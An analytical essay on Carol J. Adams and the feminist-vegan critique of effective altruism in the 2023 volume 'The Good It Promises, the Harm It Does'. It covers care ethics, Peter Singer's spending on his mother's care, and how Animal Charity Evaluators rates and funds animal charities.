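# Carol J. Adams and the feminist-vegan critique of effective altruism and longtermism

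## Who Carol J. Adams is and what the 2023 book contains

Carol J. Adams is an American feminist writer and vegan activist whose best-known book, *The Sexual Politics of Meat* (1990), connects eating animals with the domination of women. In 2023 she and two philosophers, Alice Crary of the New School for Social Research and Lori Gruen of Wesleyan University, edited *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays on effective altruism (EA), a movement and philosophy that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or time does the most good. Most of the collection concerns animals, because it began as a dispute among animal advocates over donors' money. The editors' closing chapter, the coda, is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority or, in its strong form, the top one. Longtermism is the main reason EA donors fund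 work on the risks of artificial intelligence.

### Adams before effective altruism

Adams describes herself as an independent scholar. She has a Master of Divinity from Yale, helped start a hotline for battered women in upstate New York in the 1970s, and wrote one of the earliest articles on why batterers harm animals. The National Catholic Reporter (2022) credits the hotline and her rural ministry with making her theory concrete. The theory goes back to a year she spent in Boston during her Yale degree, when she took classes with Mary Daly, a feminist philosopher at Boston College.

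Adams uses the story of how she gave up meat in her argument. In 1973 someone shot her horse. That evening, according to the Harvard Gazette's *More than just meat* (2010), she bit into a hamburger and stopped at the thought that she was eating a dead cow. She had always known where hamburgers come from but had never thought of the cow. By 1975 she had written a class paper for Daly, "The Oedible Complex", but the book took fifteen more years. She withdrew one version, and New York publishers turned down another. Then in 1987 she read the phrase "absent referent" in the work of the literary critic Margaret Homans. She told Jill Filipovic in *I think people are afraid to learn*, an interview for the book's thirty-fifth anniversary, that her years of work came together then.

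Adams uses "absent referent" to mean a living animal, or a woman, who disappears behind the words and images that turn her into something to consume. In *The Absent Referent*, Adams describes three ways this happens to animals. The cow in a hamburger is literally absent because she is dead. She is absent by definition because people change their vocabulary when they eat her, calling her "hamburger" rather than "ground cow." She is also absent as a metaphor. When a woman says that a man made her feel like a piece of meat, she uses what happened to the cow to describe what happened to herself, and her listener thinks about the woman, not the cow.

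The absent referent can also be a woman, as in Adams's usual example, a picture of a pig in a sexualized pose from the spoof magazine *Playboar*. From such examples, Adams concludes that the oppression of women and the oppression of animals are interrelated (though not equivalent), that they reinforce each other, and that activists who fight only one of them will falter. She explained this around 2015 in an interview with Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA group that rates animal charities. Several contributors to the 2023 book attack the group.

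The concept seems to me easier to accept than the thesis Adams builds on it. It is plausible that people eat an animal more readily when nothing makes them picture it, and the examples show how language helps. But her claim that the two oppressions strengthen each other is causal, and her slide show of adverts and menus can't establish it. Sympathetic readers sent her many of the images, and they have no reason to send adverts that don't fit. Adams rejects this kind of test. When a listener at Harvard in 2010 suggested that statistics would help her case, she answered "I hate statistics" and said she cared that such an image appears at all, not how often. She similarly told Filipovic that what matters is whether the framework helps people understand the culture, not how many examples she has. The Harvard remark came from a question session, so one shouldn't read too much into it, but it suggests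 how she would respond to a movement that puts numbers first.

From the 1990s Adams also worked with Josephine Donovan on a feminist ethics of care for animals, which starts from relationships, attention to particular individuals and responsibility for dependants rather than from impartial calculation. The two edited *Beyond Animal Rights* and then a larger reader, *The Feminist Care Tradition in Animal Ethics* (2007). According to Ingram Academic's description, the reader combines seven essays from the earlier book with nine others. The contributors challenged the two leading theories in the field, natural rights and utilitarianism, and suspected both of a masculine bias. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, summed over everyone affected. Gruen, the later co-editor, has an essay on empathy in the reader, according to the contents listed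 by OBNB. Adams and Gruen therefore had this disagreement with utilitarians well before anyone used the name "effective altruism".

### What effective altruism is

Accounts of effective altruism usually start with the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) names as the movement's inspiration. Singer argued that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it, and that distance is no excuse. He also wrote *Animal Liberation*, which is one reason part of the movement has focused on animals from early on. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, turned Singer's idea into an organisation. *Lessons of Effective Altruism* recounts that they first researched the cost-effectiveness of charities that fight global poverty,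 and then founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

Charity evaluators compare charities and recommend some to donors who want to do the most good. GiveWell evaluates charities that help people, and Animal Charity Evaluators has done the same for charities that help animals since 2012. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, also lists Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that works on both human and animal causes and is now called Coefficient Giving.

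In his review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, the philosopher Daniel Weltman explains the basic idea of effective altruism by saying that for an effective altruist, there is more reason to give to a charity that will help five people than to an otherwise equivalent charity that will help one. Hardly anyone would object to that. Problems arise when the charities differ in other ways, and effective altruists then rely on two further ideas. One is impartiality, the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them and however near or far they are. The other is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

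Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor can pay for a sanctuary to keep three rescued pigs for a year. The same money would fund a campaign that has a one in ten chance of getting 50,000 hens out of cages and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value of the campaign is 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000 hens. Someone who goes by expected value will probably fund the campaign, even though it will most likely fail. The comparison also requires a common unit for a pig's year in a sanctuary and a hen's life outside a cage, and it leaves out the fact that somebody already looks after these particular pigs.

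Critics of EA usually treat it as utilitarian. Crary (2020) is more careful in *Letter to a Young Philosopher*. She says that the earliest accounts of EA are broadly consequentialist, meaning that they judge an action right if it produces the best consequences, but she notes that some defenders call EA independent of any moral theory. Weltman thinks some chapters of the book may wrongly conflate EA with utilitarianism. The utilitarian label fits the way evaluators compare charities better than it fits everyone who follows their advice, since a person can give a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity and still think lying is wrong whatever its results.

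Longtermism applies the same arithmetic to people who don't exist yet. An essay in The Philosopher reduces it to two propositions, that future people count and that numbers matter. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher more sympathetic to EA than the editors are, explains the reasoning in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. Barring a catastrophe, future beings will outnumber those now alive, so longtermists think it more urgent to do good for them. If a trillion people would live if humanity avoids extinction, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of a million lives. This is why longtermists care so much about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

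Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces the link with AI through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued on utilitarian grounds in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that the top moral priority should be reducing the risks to humanity's expansion into space. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that an AI whose goals diverge from human ones could be such a risk.

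Writers on EA disagree about whether longtermism was a change of direction. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls it an outgrowth of a programme that originally dealt with poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. Gleiberman, in a working paper from the University of Antwerp, argues that emerging technology was the founders' aim all along, and that people define EA by its poverty work even though that isn't its purpose. The dates partly support Gleiberman, since Bostrom's article is older than Giving What We Can, but they don't show that the poverty work was a front. I think the safest reading is that the ideas were there early and the emphasis and money shifted later.

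Crary puts giving by EA-affiliated groups at over $400 million a year. Pettigrew cites estimates of 7,400 active members and $46 billion in pledges rather than grants.

### How the book came about

In February 2020 Crary attended an animal law and policy summit in Miami, where the attendees included sanctuary managers, vegan educators, directors of non-profits that fight factory farming, and organisers of anti-racist public health programmes. In her 2020 talk Crary recalls that some of them began to compare notes about EA. Donors who followed its principles had withdrawn significant funding, or the threat of losing money had pushed groups into programmes at odds with their missions. EcoLit Books' *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* gives the sanctuaries' account that they lost funding because feeding and caring for animals was an "ineffective" form of advocacy. One attendee proposed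 an edited volume, and another proposed that each contributor write a letter to an effective altruist. Crary based her talk on her letter, and her chapter in the book has the same title as her 2021 article.

This testimony comes from people who lost money, and it should be read with that in mind. They are well placed to say that EA changed what donors would fund, but neither a sanctuary manager's grievance nor an evaluator's ranking can settle whether the donors were wrong.

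### What is in it

The bookseller Schweitzer Online's listing for *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023) gives the full contents: a foreword by the Oxford political philosopher Amia Srinivasan, an introduction by the three editors, seventeen chapters, and a coda, also written jointly by the editors. The table groups the chapters as Weltman does.

| Chapter | Author | Subject | Weltman's grouping |
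| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Brenda Sanders | Vegan outreach in Black communities | Draws on animal advocacy |
| 2 | Simone de Lima | EA's effects in the Global South | Draws on animal advocacy |
| 3 | Christopher Sebastian | Anti-Blackness and EA | Draws on animal advocacy |
| 4 | Andrew deCoriolis and colleagues (Farm Forward) | Collusion with factory farming | Wholly animals |
| 5 | Michael D. Wise | Counting in American wildlife conservation | Wholly animals |
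| 6 | Matthew C. Halteman | Black vegans, universities and churches as neglected long shots | Broader |
| 7 | David L. Clough | A Christian alternative for animal giving | Draws on animal advocacy |
| 8 | pattrice jones | Many objections, among them callousness and lack of rigour | Broader |
| 9 | Carol J. Adams | The feminist ethics of care | Broader |
| 10 | Elan Abrell | Cultured meat | Wholly animals |
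| 11 | Michele Simon | Alternative proteins | Wholly animals |
| 12 | Krista Hiddema | Esther the pig and the worth of one animal | Wholly animals |
| 13 | Kathy Stevens | A farmed animal sanctuary | Wholly animals |
| 14 | Rachel McCrystal | Fred the goat, who freed himself | Wholly animals |
| 15 | John Sanbonmatsu | Capitalism, reification and longtermism | Broader |
| 16 | Alice Crary | Consequentialism and institutional change | Broader |
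| 17 | Lori Gruen | Reform and revolution | Broader |

By this count eleven of the seventeen chapters concern animals, seven of them entirely. Longtermism comes up only in chapters 6 and 15 and the coda, and chapter 6 treats it only briefly. Weltman regrets this because he thinks longtermism is both the most philosophically complicated part of EA and the most objectionable in practice. He also finds no discussion of EA's work for people alive today, and says a reader could come away believing nothing is wrong with it. His claim that there is no discussion is slightly too strong if Crary's chapter keeps to her 2021 article, which at least names GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Pettigrew thinks nearly all the objections count equally against EA's animal work and its human-focused work, if they count against either. He may well be right, but someone would still have to apply the objections to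 malaria nets as well as to hens, and the contributors mostly don't.

The chapters also don't defend a common thesis. Weltman observes that they almost never refer to one another. Wyatt Radzin, a much warmer reviewer, calls the book "less a single, unified argument than a bundle of questioning voices" in Oxford Public Philosophy's *A Review of 'The Good it Promises, The Harm it Does'*. She separates complaints that EA is ineffective by its own standards, such as Simon's doubts that meat substitutes replace any meat, from complaints that its whole idea of altruism is mistaken. An effective altruist can accept every complaint of the first kind and fund something else. Weltman worries that readers can't tell which kind of complaint several chapters make, including the ones on Esther and Fred.

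### FTX and the launch

The project was nearly three years old when FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's most famous donor. According to Daily Nous, a lunch with MacAskill in college had helped set his career. MacAskill advised him to "earn to give" by taking a high-paying job and donating much of the income. MacAskill was also an unpaid adviser to FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund. He resigned and wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that anyone at FTX who had committed fraud had entirely abandoned the principles of the EA community. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

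In December 2022, two months before the e-book came out, Gruen and her co-editors published a post on Oxford University Press's blog titled *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*. They opened with the young people whom EA had persuaded to make as much money as they could and give most of it away, and wrote that the crypto failures had begun to expose EA's dangers. So a book mostly about farmed animals reached the public as a comment on a financial scandal, which surely won it readers who would not have picked up an essay on sanctuaries.

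MacAskill thinks Bankman-Fried betrayed EA's principles, while the editors think those principles predictably helped to produce him. The collapse of FTX fits both accounts. To support the editors' conclusion, one would have to show that EA's reasoning makes such conduct more likely, for instance by making reckless gambles look worthwhile whenever the expected good is large enough. FTX is better evidence for the smaller charge that effective altruists, who ask charities for proof, might also have asked their largest donors for some. MacAskill himself wrote that he had put his trust in Bankman-Fried. Crary's main objections don't depend on FTX, since she had set them out in 2020 and 2021.

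Adams and her colleagues make three arguments in their critique: one from the ethics of care, one about measurement and structural injustice, and one about longtermism and AI risk.

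## The argument from the ethics of care

Care ethics goes back to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who in the 1980s studied how women approach moral dilemmas in their own lives. Earlier researchers had found that men appealed to general principles and gave firm verdicts about right and wrong. The philosopher Stephanie Collins writes in *Care Ethics* that the women Gilligan studied did neither, and focused on the conflicts that any solution would leave unresolved. Adams had applied care ethics to animals since the 1990s, and in chapter 9 of the 2023 book, "A Feminist Ethics of Care Critique of Effective Altruism", she applies it to EA.

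### The detached reasoner

Adams's argument has four steps:

1. EA's ideal reasoner is a "rational economic man". He stands outside the situation, converts every outcome into a common unit, and treats his own attachments as a source of bias.
2. Real people aren't like that. Everyone depends on someone else's care for part of their life, and so do domesticated animals.
3. Someone who reasons from outside loses sight of these relationships. He misses what a particular person or animal needs, and he misses the responsibility that comes with being the one they depend on.
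4. So effective altruists misdescribe what people owe one another and what they owe animals.

Weltman finds her portrait of the rational economic man vivid, though he thinks the chapter moves too quickly in places. In *The Sexual Politics of Meat*, a Population Balance podcast interview recorded after the 2024 US election, Adams explained where this figure comes from. She said Enlightenment philosophers modelled the human being on the white middle-class man of their own century and grouped women with animals because they assumed that men did the thinking. She thinks animal advocates later made a related mistake. Most of them are women who joined because they care about animals, yet the movement argued in terms of rights or utility when it could have reclaimed the feelings that a patriarchal culture assigns to women. Adams thinks these feelings are informative, and said of her grief for farmed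 animals that if she didn't grieve, "it would mean I wasn't caring."

The third step combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about obligation. Effective altruists can accept the claim about knowledge fairly easily, because if a sanctuary worker knows things about a pig that a distant donor doesn't, the donor can ask her. The claim about obligation, which Adams needs to reach her conclusion, is harder for them to accept. If being the person someone depends on gives you a duty that nobody else has, effective altruists can't discover that duty by collecting better data.

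On page 135 of the chapter, Adams writes that Singer and Jeff Sebo, another philosopher who works on animals, flourish as academics because a white supremacist, patriarchal society pushes other people down. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA, objects that she gives no reason to believe this causal claim. He has a point. Her remark is easier to defend as a generalisation about universities, where jobs are scarce and bias against some candidates helps the rest, than as an explanation of two particular careers. Either way, it has no bearing on whether Singer's arguments are sound. Perhaps Adams meant it to illustrate her second step, since a man who appears to stand alone often has other people looking after him.

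### Sexual harassment in animal groups

Adams also holds that the detached outlook affected how animal groups linked to EA dealt with sexual harassment. According to Weltman, Adams's chapter describes harm done by harassers in the EA community. In the Population Balance interview, Adams spoke about the animal movement in general and didn't mention EA. She said women had been telling her about sexual exploitation since *The Sexual Politics of Meat* came out in 1990. Some had signed non-disclosure agreements, and some had left the movement. She believes many major American groups protected their leaders, especially white men. These are allegations based on what women told her, and in the interview she cited no court or investigator that had confirmed them.

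The interviewer, Nandita Bajaj, drew the connection with utilitarianism. She said that groups go on honouring accused men on the grounds that powerful men can do a lot for animals. On that reasoning, a complaint against a leader whose campaigns spare many hens would look like a threat to the hens, whereas a care ethicist would start with the woman who made the complaint.

The timing counts against any claim that EA is the source of the problem, since women were telling Adams these stories more than a decade before anyone founded an EA organisation, and the movement they described talked about rights as much as utility. EA reasoning might still help people excuse such conduct, but the excuse is poor even by EA's standards. Adams says the movement lost women and wasted a lot of energy, and anyone adding up consequences should count both. *How should we respond to sexual harassment and sexual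 exploitation*, a post on Adams's website, notes that loyalty often goes to the institution and not to the victim, and expresses hope that donors' new demands for accountability will push groups to do better. Using donors' power over charities in this way is a little at odds with the rest of the 2023 book.

### Singer's mother

Adams's central example is Peter Singer paying for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. In 1999 Michael Specter, profiling Singer for The New Yorker, raised the question of how this fitted his principles, and Singer said it was "probably not the best use you could make of my money." The term "effective altruism" was not yet in use, so the principles in question were Singer's utilitarian ones.

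Adams thinks Singer was obviously right to pay for his mother's care. She suggests he could have said, "I care about my mother and have a responsibility to help her". His mother had cared for him, their lives were bound together, and now she needed him. On Adams's account, he acted on these considerations and then disowned them because his theory could not accommodate them. If that is right, his conduct was better than his theory, though his own remark implies that the theory was sound and he fell short of it.

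Pettigrew doesn't think the remark was a failure. His own grandmother spent her last decade suffering in a nursing home, and he says he feels very directly what better care is worth. But care in Britain costs an average of £800 a week, or about £200,000 over five years. Effective altruists estimate that the same money would prevent the deaths of fifty children, one for every £4,000. Perhaps Singer was still permitted to pay, Pettigrew says, but it is understandable that figures like these made him hesitate.

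The comparison is rough, and Pettigrew says he doesn't know the details of Singer's mother's illness or care. It should count only the extra cost of the care Singer bought over the care she would have had otherwise. If decent but worse care would have cost £500 a week, Singer's choice cost an extra £300 a week, or £78,000 over five years. The number of children then falls from fifty to about twenty, so the problem largely remains.

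### Does effective altruism require impartiality?

In their introduction, Adams, Crary and Gruen name impartiality as one of EA's central commitments and say that it conflicts with care ethics. Pettigrew denies that it is central. He argues that you can count your family's wellbeing for much more than a stranger's and still conclude that you should give some of your salary away, because your money does so much more for the stranger. If you give your neighbours' good *w* times the weight of a stranger's, you should still give abroad whenever a pound does more than *w* times as much good there as at home. On these estimates, £4,000 spent on bed nets will prevent a child's death, so you would need an enormous *w* to choose new chairs for the community centre instead.

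Berkey (2021), who is also sympathetic to EA, describes it differently. He lists "cosmopolitan impartiality" among the movement's core commitments, though he too thinks people with many different moral theories can accept them. Both accounts could be right, since Berkey is describing what effective altruists are committed to, and Pettigrew is showing that someone who is not impartial can end up following much of the same advice.

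Pettigrew's argument has no obvious stopping point. Once you have given £4,000, another £4,000 will prevent another death, and the same comparison applies again. In practice, many effective altruists stop at a fixed share of income, such as the tenth that members of Giving What We Can pledge. If Singer had given a tenth and paid for his mother out of the rest, he would have kept that pledge and had nothing to explain. People who think morality requires them to do the most good possible can't stop there. *Solidarity Over Charity*, a Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal article that defends mutual aid as an alternative to EA, calls them "Obligation-Oriented Effective Altruists". Adams's example is a serious problem for them, and Singer talked like one of them in 1999. It is a much smaller problem for someone who has pledged a tenth and thinks that is enough.

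### Sympathy for strangers

Adams describes Singer as trying to take "the view from nowhere", the philosophers' term for an impersonal standpoint. pattrice jones, in the chapter before hers, writes that EA encourages "a kind of calculating dispassion that can lead to callousness." Pettigrew says that the effective altruists he knows are nothing like this, and that they feel as much for their own families as anyone does but also feel for strangers what most people feel only for those close to them. He calls this a view from everywhere or, borrowing Chappell's term, "levelling-up impartiality". On his account, people calculate because they care about more sufferers than they can help and need some way to choose.

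Pettigrew then turns to care ethics itself. He takes three tenets from Collins: deliberation should include sympathy and attention to concrete particulars, people should have caring attitudes, and they should act intending to meet someone's interests. He thinks effective altruists often follow all three.

The claim about concrete particulars is the weakest of these. Evidence that nets prevent a certain number of deaths in a district is evidence about an average. Nobody ever finds out which child would have died. Effective altruists may feel sympathy for that child, but they can't attend to her as an individual the way a nurse attends to a patient. Pettigrew bases his view of their feelings on the people he has met, which is no stronger evidence than Jones's impression of the people she has met.

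Adams's own history gives Pettigrew better support than his acquaintances do. In the Population Balance interview, she explained how her horse's death led her to give up meat. She was going to bury the horse the next day, yet she was willing to eat a cow. "I was only eating animals I did not know," she said, and she concluded that she was a hypocrite. She began with grief for an animal she loved and extended the same concern to one she had never met, because she could find no good reason to treat them differently. Singer uses similar reasoning to argue that distance doesn't matter.

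If not knowing a cow is no excuse for eating her, it is hard to see why not knowing a child would be an excuse for letting the child die. Adams could reply that eating a cow is an act, whereas failing to send money is only an omission. Many moral philosophers accept that distinction, but it concerns harming and helping and has little to do with care or relationships.

### Commitments that come with a price

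In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams raised what is now called the integrity objection to utilitarianism. Pettigrew follows Nikhil Venkatesh's reading, on which a utilitarian can never commit to any principle except utilitarianism itself. She can keep promises and tell the truth as long as doing so produces the best results, but she can't commit to doing so whatever the consequences. Nor can she commit to people in this way, for example by promising to look after her mother whenever her mother needs it, because she might get the chance to save many children instead.

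Pettigrew says it wouldn't harm his relationship with his family to know that they would save fifty lives rather than help him, so long as they rarely faced that choice. But he points out that wealthy people face it all the time, because the world is so unequal and some life-saving treatments are so cheap. He admits that this may count against utilitarianism. But he doesn't think it supports care ethics, because wealthy people mostly know other wealthy people, and if they look after only their own circle, they perpetuate inequality.

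The point about inequality is a good one, but it doesn't answer Williams. The thought of his family's choice was bearable because the choice would be rare, and Pettigrew himself has shown that it isn't. Someone with Alzheimer's needs looking after every week for years. A son might ask himself each Monday whether this week's £800 would do more good elsewhere. Even if he decides in his mother's favour every time, she can't rely on him in the way she needs to. The inequality argument gives him a reason to spend less on his own circle, but it doesn't show how he can be a dependable son while he keeps the question open.

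A utilitarian could avoid this problem by adopting a policy of giving away a fixed share of her income and not calculating about the rest. She could argue that people who live this way do more good over a lifetime than people who agonise every week. This probably works as practical advice, but Adams would still object that it gives the wrong reason, because the son should pay for his mother's sake and not because a policy of paying has good results overall.

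Adams also leaves a gap, because she says that Singer had a responsibility to his mother, which he could accept, but not how much it required of him. If £200,000 was right, would £2 million have been? Presumably a devoted son may stop at some sum, and once Adams admits that, she too is weighing his mother's comfort against other things. Pettigrew notes that most people would allow trade-offs in an extreme case, such as killing one person to save a billion. Care ethics is better at explaining why Singer had a special reason to help his mother than how strong that reason was.

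### Esther and Fred

Two other contributors make similar claims about money spent on a single animal. Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. At about $1.25 to the pound, that is £480,000, enough by Pettigrew's figures to prevent 120 children's deaths. Esther's share was smaller if some of the money paid for equipment that vets could use on other large animals. Rachel McCrystal writes about Fred, a goat who freed himself and many other animals. She says she would have spent tens of thousands of dollars on his lifetime care "in a second" if it had been possible to bring him to Woodstock Sanctuary.

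Pettigrew treats both cases as the same as Singer's, but they differ in ways that matter for Adams's argument. Esther depended on the people she lived with, as Singer's mother depended on him, so they had a responsibility to her that strangers lacked. Someone who reads about Esther and sends $50 has no such relationship. Care ethics, as Adams applies it to Singer, explains why Esther's keepers should pay for her treatment, but not why a donor or a charity evaluator should. The dispute that led to the book was about donors. Fred's case is harder still, since he never reached the sanctuary, so McCrystal's reason for helping him can't be that he already depended on her.

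Radzin's review for Oxford Public Philosophy points to a different basis for these claims. She notes that the sanctuary chapters describe animals much like people, with friends, preferences and goals. Many readers are drawn to "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which permits trade-offs among pigs that it would forbid among humans. If a pig has a life of her own in the way a person does, that division looks arbitrary, and a keeper may owe her something that no benefit to other pigs can cancel. This argument is stronger than the appeal to relationships because it applies to Fred as well. But it also applies to every goat who didn't escape, and a sanctuary with $30,000 still has to decide which goats to take. The dignity of each goat doesn't settle that choice.

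Chappell argues this point most forcefully. One contributor asks whether it is acceptable to ignore animals whom advocates could save now in order to help others indirectly. He answers that if the indirect work would save more animals, refusing to do it means ignoring a larger number. He attributes the contributor's view to identifiable victim bias, people's tendency to do more for one sufferer they can picture than for many they can't. He also objects that, throughout the book, the contributors list harms to activists and sanctuaries without comparing them with the gains to anyone else.

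### Care as a means

The three editors also object to how EA funders treat sanctuaries. They say in the introduction that these funders will support a sanctuary if it does some additional good, such as inspiring visitors to give to more effective animal charities, but consider the direct benefit to the residents too small to qualify. The editors think this reduces care and empathy to mere means and makes an important part of the carers' lives invisible. Chappell replies that an animal charity exists to help animals and that an evaluator should judge it as a means to that end. He adds, unkindly, that the editors seem to think a charity's purpose is to make its employees feel seen.

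Neither side describes the other quite fairly. An evaluator who counts a rescued pig's wellbeing does count it for its own sake, but finds that rescue helps few pigs and costs a lot for each one. She leaves out any value in the caring itself, beyond its benefit to the pig. The editors believe caring has such value, and many people who have nursed a relative would agree. But the editors would need to explain why that value should decide where a donor's money goes when spending it elsewhere would benefit more animals.

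Some of the book's contributors defend sanctuaries in exactly the terms its editors reject. EcoLit Books' *Book Review* quotes Kathy Stevens, who runs a farmed animal sanctuary, as saying that "sanctuaries are vegan-makers". Hiddema argues that emotions are why people stop eating meat. David Clough thinks a visit can change someone's life, although nobody can quantify the effect. These are claims about results, and if they are true, evaluators have underrated sanctuaries and should fund more of them, which they can do without giving up any principle of EA. This also explains much of Weltman's difficulty with the Esther and Fred chapters, which argue both that EA gets the effects wrong and that the effects aren't what matters.

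### Attempts at reconciliation

Liu (2025) and Antonin Broi have recently looked for common ground between EA and care ethics. In *Beyond efficiency*, Liu accepts the criticism that Singer's version of EA overlooks personal relationships and emotional bonds, and offers a preliminary proposal for integrating it with care ethics. Broi, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Geneva, goes further in *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics*, published in the Journal of Applied Philosophy. He asks whether care ethicists, who have been among EA's most vocal critics, have a compelling objection "at the ethical level". He argues that the two approaches are largely compatible and can be seen as complementary or even converging.

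How plausible this is depends on the version of EA. A person can look after her mother because she is her mother, give a tenth of her income to whichever charity does the most good, and feel no contradiction. Someone who believes that every pound must go where it does the most good can't reason that way about her mother, so she still faces the conflict that Adams found in Singer. Broi's conclusion is about ethical theory, so Adams could accept it and still hold that EA funders treated sanctuaries badly.

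## The argument about measurement, charity evaluators and structural injustice

Adams, Crary and Gruen also object to how EA distributes money among animal advocacy groups. They argue that charity evaluators reward results they can count and donors follow the ratings, so groups must change their programmes to match or lose funding. In their view, this reduces work that might change the food system, because such work rarely produces countable results in time for the next grant.

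Critics say EA has a measurability bias, a preference for work whose results are easy to count. This complaint is a version of the institutional critique, which holds that EA relieves suffering case by case while neglecting, or propping up, the institutions that cause it. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary tests the complaint against the 2019 ratings of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE). Eight of the nine groups in ACE's top two tiers worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions inside industrial farming. ACE explained that it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare work than in those of long-term attempts to change the system.

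Six out of eight is what one would expect from a biased evaluator, but also from a fair one if welfare campaigns are the most cost-effective option. ACE's explanation is more informative, because an evaluator can be very sure of a small effect and unsure of a large one. There is also good evidence that donors follow the ratings. ACE says a recommendation generally raises a charity's income, and according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026), ACE's fund paid recommended charities $1,897,538 in February 2026.

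It is harder to show that other groups lose what these groups gain. Crary reports that evaluators "partly defund" the groups they rate as ineffective, and that advocates often keep quiet for fear of alienating funders. She also says EA brought substantial new money to animal advocacy, and money from new donors doesn't reduce the older groups' funding.

### How ACE chooses charities now

*Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026* (Mak, 2026) reports that 28 charities passed ACE's first screening and six went on to a full evaluation. To pass, a charity must work on farmed or wild animals, the most numerous groups, and meet a minimum income. ACE staff then look at each applicant's theory of change (its account of how its activities benefit animals) and roughly estimate its cost-effectiveness.

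Animal Charity Evaluators' *Evaluation Criteria* describes how ACE carried out its full evaluations in 2025. Where they can, staff estimate "suffering-adjusted days", roughly the days of intense pain that a programme spares animals. They adjust for how bad the pain is, how likely the species is to be sentient and how much it can feel. They allow for what would have happened anyway and for other groups' share of the credit, then divide by the programme's full cost. If the plausible answers differ by orders of magnitude, they use a simpler measure, such as the number of animals spared or people reached. They also check how much more money the charity could use and whether it treats its staff well.

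The charge that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) ignores long-term change no longer fits, if it ever did. ACE's *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) includes Dansk Vegetarisk Forening, which lobbies for plant-based food and influenced $65 million of Danish government funding. But sorting the 2025 list roughly as Crary sorted the 2019 one gives a similar ratio. Nine of the ten charities deal with animals that people eat. Six of those nine (67%) mainly seek better treatment within the industry, compared with 75% in 2019, and the other three mainly try to change what people eat. With numbers this small, the difference between 67% and 75% means little.

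Measurability bias remains a problem. "We often have to restrict our analysis to more easily measurable outcomes," Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) write, and they name shifts in public attitudes and systemic change among the things that fit their method badly. The Good Food Fund, one of the 2025 charities, trains chefs, runs youth programmes and holds an annual summit to shift diets in China. In 2026 ACE decided not to re-evaluate it, partly because, as Mak explains, ACE now wants "more measurable shifts in outcomes" from charities that work in unpredictable environments. The fund may have been achieving less than ACE had hoped, but a demand for measurement counted against a group trying to change a national food system.

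Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) has a separate programme, Movement Grants, for younger charities and riskier work, which helps, though the grants are smaller. Community groups may also be too small to be recommended, because ACE recommends only charities that can make good use of the extra money it expects to send them, which it estimates at $200,000 or more a year. A neighbourhood vegan group might do excellent work and have no use for that much. ACE's *How We Evaluate Charities* states that the aim is to find a few outstanding opportunities rather than grade every organisation. Donors who treat a group's absence from the list as a bad mark are therefore misreading it, but the group still loses their money.

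### Black neighbourhoods, Brazil and India

Brenda Sanders, who wrote the book's first chapter, promotes vegan food in Black communities in the United States. Crary says groups of this kind work through churches, markets and fairs, which are harder to count than leaflets. Sanders says from experience that campaigns for meat substitutes do little where she works, because people can't afford the products and live in food deserts, areas with few shops that would sell them. An outsider could check this specific claim. She also claims that only someone who knows how activism works in Black communities can judge whether it is effective. Weltman can't tell how effective she thinks her own work is, so he can't tell whether she rejects EA's standard or believes she meets it.

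Adams may well be able to meet the demand for evidence. One EA commenter on her example thought the programmes might be cost-effective because they seemed well attended. Attendance is easy to count, but finding out what people eat six months later takes money and staff. Large charities can afford such follow-up and small ones often can't, so a demand for evidence can favour large charities even when the evaluator has no preference between leaflets and church suppers.

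Simone de Lima makes a related complaint about international campaigns in Brazil. She says that meat substitutes are too expensive and too hard to find outside the cities, and that advertisements for them have reinforced blonde, white beauty standards. She also objects when animal groups celebrate new vegan products from agribusiness and fast-food companies whose allies in Congress are dismantling environmental and animal protection laws. A count of plant-based products sold would not measure any of these problems. Her examples show that the problems exist, but not how large they are compared with the benefits. EA donors also do not always overlook Brazilian groups. Animal Charity Evaluators rated Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira highly in 2019 and recommended it again in 2025, when it credited the group with over 16 million plant-based meals in schools, hospitals and community kitchens.

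The best of the three cases is in chapter 4, by Andrew deCoriolis and colleagues at Farm Forward. They look at cage-free campaigns in countries such as India, where factory farms haven't yet taken over and some eggs still come from hens that roam freely all their lives. Eggs labelled "cage-free" come from factory farms. They are slightly better than caged eggs and far worse than traditional ones, which carry no label. But a conscientious middle-class shopper who sees the label, endorsed by an animal group, takes it for the kind choice. An evaluator who counted hens out of cages could therefore record a success while shoppers switched from traditional eggs to worse, cage-free ones.

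The chapter's evidence is mainly an explanation of how the label could mislead. Measuring how much harm the label does would require finding out which eggs people bought before they switched to cage-free. Effective altruists can accept this criticism without changing any of their principles, and Chappell, who dislikes nearly everything else in the book, called this its most constructive chapter.

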